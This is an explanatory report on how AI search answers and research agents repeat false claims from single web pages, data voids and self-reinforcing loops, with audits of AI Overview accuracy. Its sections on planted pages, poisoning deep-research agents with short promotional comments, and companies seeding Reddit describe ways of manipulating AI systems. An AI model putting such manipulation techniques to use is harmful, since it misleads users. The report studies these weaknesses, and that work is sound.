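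A single false page can mislead a model even when truthful pages are available. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested six leading models on an artificial internet, with one plausible false article at the top of the search results. It reports that accuracy collapsed and that the models did little extra searching, although they could freely reach truthful articles. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes a similar test with ten search results. Models accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time when one result was fabricated and at least 98% of the time when five or more were, so the first fabricated result had most of the effect. The model that answered Elliott had a further disadvantage, because it probably had no truthful page to find.

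### Relevance and credibility

People often judge a claim by who makes it. In an early test of whether language models do the same, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) showed models pairs of real web passages on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. One passage supported "yes" and the other "no", and the researchers counted how often a model's answer followed each. Across five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, a passage's relevance to the question mattered far more than signs that it was written carefully. Adding a line saying that the text was about the question made a passage more persuasive, while adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or made it less persuasive.

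The models in that experiment are now old. The researchers did not give them web addresses or publication dates, so the models could evaluate how a passage was written but had little information about its publisher.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, companies and places, and attributed each version to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. So models do take account of credibility when they know the source of a claim and have an alternative claim to compare it with.

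Repeating a claim overrode this preference, but attributing it to a second person did not. When the same social media user's version appeared twice, all 13 models favored it over the government's, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. When the researchers instead showed that version once and attributed it to two social media users, the models still favored the government's.

A corporate website repeats its own claims. The headcount on the front page may appear again in the company history and the job postings, and a search system could pass several of these passages to the model. It is unknown whether this happened in Elliott's searches. A preference for credible sources doesn't help when only one source is available. The model then has to repeat the source, attribute the claims to it or decline to answer.

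### Declining to answer

Models are not good at declining to answer questions. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Google and two universities, found that models declined less often when they were given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the share fell from 84.1% to 52%, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is welcome, because documents let a model correctly answer questions it would otherwise have had to guess at. But the models also often gave wrong answers when the documents did not contain enough information.

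In a more recent test, reported in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) explicitly told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions they should have declined. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions whose answers were in the documents. All 12 are much smaller than the leading commercial models, so Google's may well do better.

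Even a model that followed this instruction perfectly could have misled Elliott. Joren and colleagues call context sufficient if it contains a plausible answer, even if that answer is wrong. The Brownsville website had plausible answers to both of his questions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites an experiment by Setiawan on small models, in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A model can recognize that the Brownsville site is misleading only by considering who published it and whether anyone else agrees.

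### Data voids in chatbots

For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots about false claims from Kremlin-linked websites. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, though the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 13.5%. The Kremlin-linked sites were cited in 34 answers, almost all of them to prompts about obscure details that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers attributed these citations mainly to data voids.

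Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created data voids by inventing 56 harmless false topics and publishing one web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. The 31% is not directly comparable with the 5% above, because an answer could count here without endorsing the claim. But the invented topics had no published refutations, unlike many of the Kremlin claims.

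Two of the topics were fictional startups, which makes them the closest match to the Brownsville company. The page about MoneyLedger, a supposed tracker of public spending, appeared in eight of nine answers, while the page about the other startup, a maker of an anti-aging drug, appeared in three of nine.

Only 26.8% of the 149 chatbot answers that used a page's content contained any hedge, such as a remark that the claim was unverified. Hedges were more common when the question was skeptical, appearing in 53.8% of ChatGPT's answers and 29.4% of Gemini's. For neutral questions, like Elliott's "what is" question, Gemini hedged in one of 18 answers.

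Gemini's use of the researchers' page depended most on how established the website was. Gemini used or linked to the page in 78.3% of its answers when the site was old and well connected, in 14.3% when the site was new and the researchers had submitted it to Google, and in none when the site was new and they had left search engines to discover it. The Brownsville site was new, so these results suggest it was fairly unlikely to be used. However, Guerra and colleagues tested Gemini with web search rather than AI Overviews, and the two may choose pages differently.

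### How much evidence the answer added

A short calculation shows what Elliott could have learned from each thing he saw. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that one in ten LLCs like this one is a real operating business, so the odds are 1 to 9. A rule of probability called Bayes' rule says how to update them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the business is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is fictional)

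Suppose that 90% of real businesses have a detailed corporate website. When such a site took weeks of work, perhaps 3% of fictional businesses had one. Finding a site then multiplied the odds that a business was real by 30, from 1 to 9 to 30 to 9, which is a probability of about 77%. If cheap AI builders raise the share of fictional businesses with a site to 30%, an equally good site is much weaker evidence, because it multiplies the same starting odds by only 3, which gives a probability of 25%.

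Next, the reader sees an AI answer that draws only on the website. Given what the site says, the answer would read the same whether or not the business was real, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the probability at 25%. A reader who mistakes the answer for a second, independent source as strong as the website multiplies the odds by 3 again and arrives at 50%.

The lack of other sources is evidence that the company is fictional, though, because a real company with 850 employees would almost always turn up elsewhere, in news reports, customers' announcements or former employees' profiles. If 5% of real companies that size and 95% of fictional ones leave no trace outside their own website, finding no other source cuts the probability that the company is real from 25% to under 2%. The reporters found this lack of sources slowly, by searching for the executives one at a time. Google's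 systems were well placed to detect it, but the sentence that Elliott quotes about the award doesn't indicate that other sources were missing.

### Would ordinary search have been any better?

Google could reasonably reply that its ordinary results would also have listed the website, probably near the top. Those results listed other dubious companies' websites for years, and they still appear below the AI Overview. A list of links can mislead people too, as Golebiewski and boyd showed long before AI Overviews existed.

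But readers can see from a list of search results when there are few sources. Most of the results for Harrold-Oklaunion are visibly automatic filler, and finding only one relevant website for a multinational oil company is a reason for suspicion. A written paragraph about a company with one source reads much like one about Shell, and Guerra and colleagues argue that a written answer hides this warning.

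In an AI answer, Google's software also writes the text that readers see. An ordinary search result could have shown the company's own boast about a prize, but the software used that boast to list the company among the winners, in a generated sentence that need not appear on any web page.

### Possible remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy, which Google promised, is to show no AI Overview when reliable sources are scarce. A real bakery with only its own website would lose its summary but keep its ordinary listing, which is a tolerable loss. A bigger concern is that models misjudge which questions they can answer. Among the models that Chen and colleagues tested, one of the most cautious still answered 40.7% of the questions it should have declined and refused 27.0% of those it could have answered. Joren and colleagues did better by combining a separate check of the documents with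 the model's own estimate of its confidence. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10%, and it lets an operator decide how many questions to leave unanswered. A strict setting would affect small businesses most, because they have the fewest pages written about them.

Alternatively, Google could name the sole source: "According to its own website, the company has 850 employees. No other source was found." This would keep small businesses visible and tell readers the most important fact, that the company is the only source. Software outside the language model could add the notice by counting the websites behind an answer, which would be safer than relying on the model to hedge. However, an honest new company would carry the same notice as a fictional one, and Robertson and colleagues cite research suggesting that warnings about unknown sources may slightly reduce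 trust in accurate ones. This drawback seems acceptable because the notice would be true for both companies.

The strictest option is to require independent corroboration before repeating a claim. This would block claims from most fictional companies, but also from most family caterers, which may go decades without a newspaper mentioning them. It is also hard to apply, because two pages can agree without being independent. A business directory may copy a company's website, and one person can build two sites. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test for AI research agents, similarly describes its own two routes to the right answer as agreeing but not statistically independent. The Texas registry is independent of the company's marketing, but it can confirm only that the LLC exists.

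The best rule probably depends on the claim. Google can safely rely on a bakery's website for its opening hours, and can attribute a company's description of its business to the company. Claims about size, credentials and prizes should have an outside source, and for a prize the obvious source is whoever awards it. This wouldn't hurt a small firm that had really won, as long as the magazine had published its list of winners.

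## Other false pages that AI answers repeated, and how such claims circulate

The Brownsville website is an imperfect test of AI Overviews, because Google has not said when it indexed the site and nobody has explained what the site was for. Other cases are easier to interpret because people published the false page on purpose. They knew what they had made up and when they put it online, so they could watch for the claim to appear in an answer.

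### False pages published as tests

In February 2026 the BBC published an experiment by Thomas Germain, one of its technology reporters. He had posted a page on his personal website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" that ranked him first. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had received a tip about manipulating AI tools a couple of weeks earlier. The trick took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

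Lily Ray, a search consultant, quotes his results in *The AI Slop Loop*. Within 24 hours, AI Overviews, Google's Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's chatbot Claude was not. Google objected that hardly anyone would search for the topic, and Gizmodo found that Google's own data showed a flat line for search interest in it. Google also told the BBC that it was working to keep AI Overviews from appearing in data voids.

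Ray had run a similar test in January. She published an AI-written article on her blog about a made-up core update (a broad change to how Google ranks pages). The article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews confirmed the update. When Ray asked about the pizza, the answer connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. Her article had not made that connection, so the model had added a true fact that made the false claim more believable. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that it did not match Google's official announcements.

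Ray wondered whether her blog had an advantage because it was well known in her field. Germain's website had very little traffic and no reputation in competitive eating, but AI answers repeated its false page just as quickly. Both sites existed before the tests, however, an advantage that the newly registered Brownsville site lacked.

These tests show that one page can be enough to get a false claim into AI answers. The claims were new, so the models could not have learned them in training, and the answers repeated them within a day. The tests are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Germain and Ray chose both the false claim and the question, and a reporter has no story if no AI answer repeats the fake page. The experiment by Guerra and colleagues is better evidence of frequency because they also counted the attempts that failed.

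Ray's test also confused at least one person. On 26 January, foxyalicia (2026), in *Google AI Reporting on Fake Core Update News Reports*, asked members of a webmasters' forum about an "Authenticity Update" that Google's AI was describing in detail. Google's official list of updates did not include it, but Ray, whom the writer understood to be an expert, appeared to confirm it, including the pizza joke. Ray replied the same day that there had been no update and that she had removed the article from search results. She later deleted the article after people told her they had seen the story in news feeds and on sites that copy other sites' articles.

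### Jokes that became facts

Some of the false pages that AI answers repeat were not written to test AI. In 2020 the Welsh journalist Ben Black wrote an April Fool's story for a community news site, Cwmbran Life, claiming that Guinness World Records had recognized the town of Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. Five years later an AI Overview presented the record as real, according to Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool’s Joke As True*. The AI summary left out the story's 1 April date, which had given the original readers a clue that it was a joke.

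The novelist Chuck Wendig has no cat, but in December 2025 he found that AI Overviews said he had one called Boomba. The answer cited a website called Wengie Wiki, which suggests that the model had confused him with somebody else. According to later answers, Boomba had died and Wendig had adopted a cat called Franken. Google cited Wendig's own blog for this, but PC Gamer's *Google's AI overview search results are so dumb* points out that he had never used either name there. The answers also included claims that he had cancer and had publicly converted to Christianity.

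Wendig wrote about this on his blog. He ended the post by introducing an invented cat, Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, which he called "definitely real" and said wore a little top hat and spoke limited Cantonese. Six weeks later, AI Overviews were presenting the cat as real.

The two errors have different causes. Nobody had published that Boomba belonged to Wendig, so Google's software either made that up or attached it to the wrong man. Sir Mewlington appeared on a real page by the person most likely to know, and the model treated the joke as fact. The Brownsville answers resemble the second error. A better check that answers match their sources could have prevented the Boomba error, but it would not have caught the Sir Mewlington one.

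By 19 February, Google's answer had changed. In terribleminds' *Vital Cat Update An Update to the Update* (2026), Wendig complained that it now called his cat a joke, and he listed his animals again, adding an emu named Hamburger. He guessed that PC Gamer's article had caused the correction. The next day a reader asked Google whether Wendig was allergic to cats. Google answered that he was but lived with one anyway, citing the new post and giving the cat's full name. The correction to one answer had not carried over to a slightly different question, even though a truthful article was already available.

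That also limits what a single screenshot can prove, whether or not it shows a false answer. Elliott's two screenshots show Google's answers to two exact queries on particular days, and someone who typed "Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals employees" might have got a different answer.

### Comments on popular pages

The false claims about hot dogs, cats and the Brownsville company concerned subjects that almost nobody else had written about. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) instead studied popular subjects, such as where to eat in Austin or how to cancel a cable contract. They targeted deep-research agents, which are AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with sources.

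The researchers tested three openly available agents with 176 questions on 11 topics and found that they kept returning to the same few pages. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where the public supplies the content. One agent fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons. A false comment on a page like that could affect the answers to many questions.

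To test this without misleading anyone, the researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent, leaving the real web unchanged, and added about 13 words promoting something fictional, such as a Mexican restaurant called Sol Azteca. The altered page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When it did, the report named the fictional product or business 38% to 51% of the time, or in 22% to 37% of all reports.

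The results varied a lot by topic. When agents had seen the altered page, fictional alternatives to a roadside assistance club appeared in at least 45% of their reports, while a fictional cryptocurrency never appeared in more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models are more skeptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. Agents rarely or never saw an altered page when the question was about supplements for building muscle or losing weight, because few public discussion pages came up repeatedly for those questions. But in a separate run of 460 questions adapted from online supplement forums, 10% of reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

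404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* brought the research to a wider public. Elliott cites its headline, which is broader than the experiment. Zhang and colleagues attacked three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They did not attack AI Overviews, ChatGPT or any other commercial product, because that would have required posting false text on the live web. For commercial systems they could only count citations. Sites with public contributions supplied 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of 748 in OpenAI's equivalent.

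Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking told 404 Media that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been covertly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their messages (*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). This shows that companies think the method works, but not how many answers they changed.

The obvious defense is to exclude such sites, but this can remove firsthand experience from answers about a restaurant or a cable company. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the sites for one agent, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn, however, that their scoring could easily miss what readers lose. Filters that look for garbled text did not help, because the planted sentences were more fluent than what people normally write on Reddit.

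### From a one-way chain to a feedback loop

In most of these cases, the claim passed from a false page to an AI answer to a reader. In a feedback loop, the AI answer also leads to new web pages that repeat the claim, and later AI answers use those pages as sources.

When a false claim spreads in a chain, removing the first page stops it, as Hostinger did with the Brownsville site. That doesn't work for a loop, because copies remain on websites with different owners and look like separate sources that agree. Requiring two sources would have kept the claim that the Brownsville company had 850 employees out of an AI Overview, but it would not stop a claim that had already been copied to another website.

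Jon Goodey, a search specialist, set off the best-documented example in March 2026. He was using Perplexity, an AI search service, to gather marketing news for a newsletter. One of its answers stated that a Google core update was under way, citing and linking to an article by Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Roundtable. *Search Tools Fight Spam and Fake News* (Denis, 2026) reports that both the article and the link were invented. Goodey noticed but published the story in his LinkedIn newsletter to see whether anyone would challenge it.

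A few readers did. Meanwhile, the newsletter reached the first page of Google's results for "Google March update 2026", and AI Overviews presented the update as fact, according to Goodey's account in Search Engine Journal. ChatGPT also repeated the claim. The established trade press ignored the story, but other websites published long articles that added new details, including a "Gemini 4.0 Semantic Filter" and a "Discover 2.0 Engine". One was a 2,000-word guide to recovering from the update. Goodey admitted the update was fake on 17 March, a week after its supposed release.

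The claim completed the loop at least once, since an AI answer led to a web page that other AI answers then used. The page was knowingly published as a test, but someone less careful could have published the same item in good faith. Goodey believes that the AI Overviews lent the story credibility and so encouraged other websites to copy it. Those websites could equally have taken it from LinkedIn or ordinary search results, and neither Denis nor Search Engine Journal reports that a later AI answer cited one of the embellished versions.

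Then, on 27 March, Google released a real core update. Anyone who searched for the March 2026 core update after that could also find articles about a fictional update with the same name. If a model combined details of the two, the error would be hard to catch, because the main claim, that Google had released the update, would be true.

Ray's example lasted longer, but its history is harder to reconstruct. In 2025 she asked Perplexity for the latest search news and read about a "Perspective" core update that Google had supposedly released that September. She knew at once that this was wrong, because Google had not named its core updates in years. Perplexity cited two pages from search marketing agencies' blogs, both of which she judged to be AI-written. The story spread to more websites, and months later ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode were still describing how the "Perspectives"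 update had changed rankings. When she pressed a model, its response seemed to reflect that there had been no such update.

Ray's working theory is that one AI-written article contains an invented detail, automated sites rewrite it, more sites rewrite those versions, and eventually the detail has enough citations for a search system to accept it. That fits what she saw, and two agency blogs are unlikely to have invented the same update independently. But she did not trace which page came first or establish that any of the sites took the story from an AI answer. The sites could also have copied one another, with AI answers repeating the story only afterward.

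Ray's January test shows how quickly a false claim becomes hard to trace. She writes that her blog was the only source for the fake update when AI Overviews first repeated it. By 26 January, a forum member called foxyalicia was complaining about several websites with stories on core updates that did not exist. Some of them may have copied Ray. Another member suggested as an explanation that publishers post such stories in advance, to be ready when people start searching, and add the facts if a real update follows.

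Both examples concern Google updates, which is probably not a coincidence. Whether a false claim keeps circulating depends on how many new pages each existing page leads to. If ten false pages lead to twelve more, the claim spreads, but if they lead to only two, it dies out. Website owners search anxiously for news of core updates, and marketing agencies win clients by explaining them first, often with AI writing tools, whereas few people have a reason to write a follow-up about hot dogs. Loops should therefore be most common on subjects where many people publish quickly and few check.

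The false claim that Wendig owned a cat also circulated. He wrote a blog post in response to the AI Overview about Boomba, and later AI Overviews used that post as their source. These later answers included a new name and a hat, but they repeated the original error with a better citation than before.

### Was Brownsville a loop?

According to the published facts about Brownsville, somebody put up a website, apparently with an AI builder, and Google's AI Overviews repeated its claims to Elliott. He mentions no directory, company profile or news item that copied the claims from an AI answer. When the reporters searched for the executives, they found nothing, which suggests the claims were not copied much.

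As far as anyone knows, the claims began on the website and reached only the people who asked Google about it, so they did not form a loop. AI probably wrote both the website's text and Google's answers, but the website builder's text, unlike Goodey's, was not a misplaced search answer.

The claims about the company could have spread further. Automated business directories collect company details, and an AI writing tool asked to list oil-storage firms in Texas might have found the site and included the company. The site was online for at least about ten weeks, and the lack of known copies may only mean that nobody was interested in the company. Elliott's article, which contradicts the AI Overviews, is the only page they are known to have prompted.

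### How much AI-written text search systems cite

AI systems cite AI-written pages often enough to make loops more than a curiosity. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the same websites that ordinary users see. The answers cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classified about 16% of those as AI-written.

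AI-written pages made up more than a quarter of Copilot's citations and about 15% of Gemini's, but less than 10% of Perplexity's and ChatGPT's. The 25 websites that the systems cited most often, such as Wikipedia and government sites, accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. Nearly all the rest came from many obscure websites, and two thirds of the sites with any AI-written page had just one. The Brownsville site was also obscure, and such sites usually have the least outside information about who runs them.

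The figure of 16% is more likely to be too low than too high. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same share of AI-written pages among those cited, the true figure would be about 23%, although people may have written some of those 105 articles. Allaham and Diakopoulos also checked 200 of the pages Pangram had flagged and found no disclosure of AI use.

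AI-written pages can be accurate. Some of the flagged pages were on the US government's archive of medical papers, and many people now use AI to polish text that they have checked. The share of AI-written sources measures how much AI-written material AI answers could repeat, but nobody has measured how many errors are repeated this way.

Copilot and Gemini are different products from AI Overviews. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied AI Overviews in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, using searches on subjects such as health and money, where bad information can do serious harm. AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than pages by people, even when the researchers compared pages with the same search ranking. The gap came mainly from citations to pages outside the search results the researchers had retrieved.

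This does not necessarily mean that Google's software favors text because AI wrote it. Pages that people generate for search traffic often answer one narrow question in plain, complete sentences, which makes them easy to summarize. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) rated the websites that AI Overviews cite as more credible on average than those on the accompanying first page of search results, though nearly 30% of the cited websites did not appear on that page. A system can favor reputable websites overall and still cite an obscure AI-written page when a question is unusual.

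### What AI-written sources do to answers

Only a few experiments have tested how answers change as AI text builds up among the sources. *RAG Collapse* (2026) ran simulations in which language models, including GPT-5.2 Chat, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, retrieved articles they had written themselves. Their responses collapsed, a term that research on AI-generated data generally uses for a loss of variety. On the web, a model mostly retrieves text written by people and other models, and the paper leaves the effect of one model reading another's articles for later work.

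*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) examines the search stage and describes a decline in two steps. Competent AI-written pages first crowd out other sources, and then worse material gets in. The first step is easy to overlook because each page may be good even though there is less variety overall. When the researchers added deliberately harmful pages, BM25, a standard formula that ranks pages by matching words, let through about 19% of the harmful content. Ranking systems built on language models let less of it through.

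That result is encouraging for Google, which has such models. But a ranking system can only hold back pages it can distinguish from good ones, and the text of the Brownsville site was as bland as a real oil company's.

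## How often AI Overviews are wrong or unsupported

Tests with planted pages show that AI Overviews can repeat a false claim. To estimate how often AI Overviews are wrong, researchers need to test a large set of searches chosen before anyone has seen the answers. In 2026 the AI startup Oumi ran such a test for The New York Times, using questions with known answers. Xu and colleagues ran another, using searches that were popular at the time, and checked whether the pages Google linked to supported its answers.

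### Oumi's test for The New York Times

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as 4,326 short questions, each with a single, indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Oumi used software to enter the questions into Google, take a screenshot of each AI Overview and collect the passages its links pointed to. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the passages supported each claim.

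The results appeared in April in a New York Times article, which the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the hardest questions, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

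Oumi graded correctness only on the question asked, but checked whether everything in the overview was supported. An overview that gave the right year therefore counted as correct even if it made a false remark about something else. A single unsupported remark made a correct answer "ungrounded". In February, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported.

Some errors were easy to trace. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, although the museum opened in May 1986. One of the pages it linked to, a Wikipedia article, gave both years. In response to a question about Yo-Yo Ma, Google said there was no record of his induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the hall's website, which lists him.

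It is less clear why support got worse as accuracy improved. A stronger model may add more facts from its training that the linked pages don't mention. Oumi also could not see what the model had received, so some of the missing support may be on pages that Google used but did not show.

### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson told Ortiz that the study "uses one AI to grade another", relies on an old benchmark full of errors and doesn't reflect what people search for (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026).

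Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions, or roughly 130, have something wrong with them, so "full of errors" is an exaggeration. But the flawed questions matter when the measured error rate is only 9%. If Google unfairly lost a point on every one of them, its real error rate on the test would be about 6%.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) describe Google's own cleaned version of the test, which has 1,000 questions, in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed duplicates, resolved conflicts between sources and allowed a range for numerical answers. Oumi replied to Google that Gemini models score about the same on both versions, but this is partly because Google also made the cleaned test harder, which weakens this defense. Resolving the conflicts and adding the ranges raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, working without search, from 54.0 to 58.4 out of 100. Haas and colleagues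 then discarded the easiest questions, which lowered the score to 55.6, close to the 55.1 on the original test.

Still, flawed questions can hardly explain why Google's score on the same test rose by six points in four months. They also have little effect on the figures for how often overviews were supported, because HallOumi++ compared the overviews with web pages rather than with SimpleQA's answers.

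The complaint about AI grading is weak for correctness, because comparing a short answer with a known one is easy. When Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that a ChatGPT grader had marked, they disagreed with it on two. Google's cleaned test also uses an automatic grader. Judging support is harder, and Oumi checked its judges by hand only on small samples, one of them of 25 overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a study of health searches, compared an earlier, public version of HallOumi with human coders on 100 statements. The coders marked 67 as supported and the model marked 54. If HallOumi++ is similarly strict, the 56% figure is too high.

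Google is right that SimpleQA doesn't resemble ordinary searching. OpenAI's trainers kept a question only if at least one of four model answers was wrong, and 119 of the questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's objection was "somewhat valid", but that outside tests are crucial because companies have a conflict of interest.

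In one respect, though, SimpleQA is easier than real life. The trainers had to find sources on at least two websites for each question, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. A question about Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals could not have qualified. Oumi's 91% therefore measures accuracy on obscure but documented facts, and it may greatly overstate accuracy on data voids.

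The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* also notes that Oumi did not compare AI Overviews with ordinary search results. Without that comparison, the study cannot show whether Google's users now get more wrong answers than before.

### The audit of trending searches

Xu and colleagues used software to collect trending searches in 19 categories from Google Trends every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and run them from a location in Virginia. Of 55,393 searches, 13.7% produced an AI Overview. Questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. The rate was 84.3% for searches beginning with "how" and 47.9% for those beginning with "who".

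The researchers then used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the linked pages.

| What the linked pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% |
| Support in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% |
| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

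Of the AI Overview claims examined, 4.1% conflicted with at least one of their own sources and 7.0% did not appear in those sources, about 11% in total. In one contradiction, Google wrote that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although a linked page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked.

WashU (2026), the researchers' university, describes the 11% as an upper limit. The software did not read pages on sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The software also read some pages hours or days after Google had. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims matched their sources, mainly because weather sites had updated their forecasts in the meantime.

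Trending searches are also an unusual sample. More than half of those in the audit were about sports, and the audit probably missed most uncommon searches because a search trends when many people make it at once. The audit also understates how often people see AI Overviews. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 they appeared for 51.5% of a representative set of real users' searches but only 8.1% of trending ones.

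The audit found that AI Overviews cited more credible websites than the first page of results as a whole, but slightly less credible ones than the top results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the websites that AI Overviews cited averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for all the links on the first page. The top link alone scored 0.777, against 0.740 for the AI Overviews on the same searches. The top three links also scored slightly higher than the AI Overviews.

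These scores come from news website ratings published in 2023, so they could not have covered a company website registered in 2026. Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of sources was largely independent of how well claims were supported.

### Why the support figures differ

Oumi's 56% is a share of whole answers, while the audit's 11% is a share of individual claims. The average overview in the audit had about 13 claims. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only 0.89<sup>13</sup>, or 22%, of overviews would be fully supported. The actual share was 41.9%, because unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same overviews. The other 58% had at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's 56%.

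The two studies' results still differ when both are measured by claim. Oumi found support for 67% of claims, and the audit by Xu and colleagues found support for 89%. One likely reason is that Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. If a supporting fact appeared two paragraphs below the highlighted passage, Oumi would count the claim as unsupported and Xu and colleagues would count it as supported. The researchers also used different judges and questions.

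Agnoli and colleagues got an even lower figure when they put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, they estimated that the linked pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements, give or take about 12 points. They suggest the figure was lower because their questions were more complex than those in the other studies. Complexity can explain only part of the difference, since HallOumi rated just 52.2% of statements as supported even for the simplest questions, compared with 46.3% for the most complex. The difference probably depends more on which judge was used and which text was checked.

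### "Tens of millions" of errors an hour

The New York Times article reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The number comes from a short multiplication:

wrong answers an hour = searches an hour × share with an AI Overview × error rate

Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, according to internal data from January 2025 cited in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025). That is about 571 million an hour. Oumi found an error rate of 9% for February. An estimate of wrong answers per hour depends most on the share of searches that show an AI Overview.

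| Share of searches with an AI Overview | AI Overviews an hour | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 571 million | 51 million |
| 50% | 285 million | 26 million |
| 13.7% | 78 million | 7 million |

For the errors to reach 20 million, at least 39% of searches would need an AI Overview. Grossman and colleagues' figure of 51.5% is above that, as are two estimates reported in July by Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026), 43% from the analytics company Similarweb and 48% from its competitor Semrush. By November, Search Engine Roundtable was reporting more than 80%. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives an estimate of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, exactly the total in the middle row.

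The error rate is the weaker part of the calculation. It comes from questions that OpenAI selected because models got them wrong, while many real searches are for tomorrow's weather or a store's opening hours. If AI Overviews appeared on half of ordinary searches and were wrong 2% of the time, there would be about 6 million wrong answers an hour. Oumi did not count false details in overviews that answered the main question correctly, and counting them would raise the total. "Millions an hour" holds under most reasonable assumptions, but "tens of millions" depends on an error rate that nobody has measured on ordinary searches.

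Neither study uses a sample close to this. SimpleQA consists of hard trivia, and trending searches are mostly about the news. Ordinary searches include a vast number of rare queries. Google says 15% of each day's searches have never been made before, which is about two billion a day at five trillion searches a year. Most of these are probably new wordings of familiar questions, but some are searches for obscure companies.

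### True answers and supported answers

Whether a claim is true and whether the linked pages support it are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Linked pages support it | Linked pages do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | A temperature that was right when Google showed it, on a weather page that has since changed |
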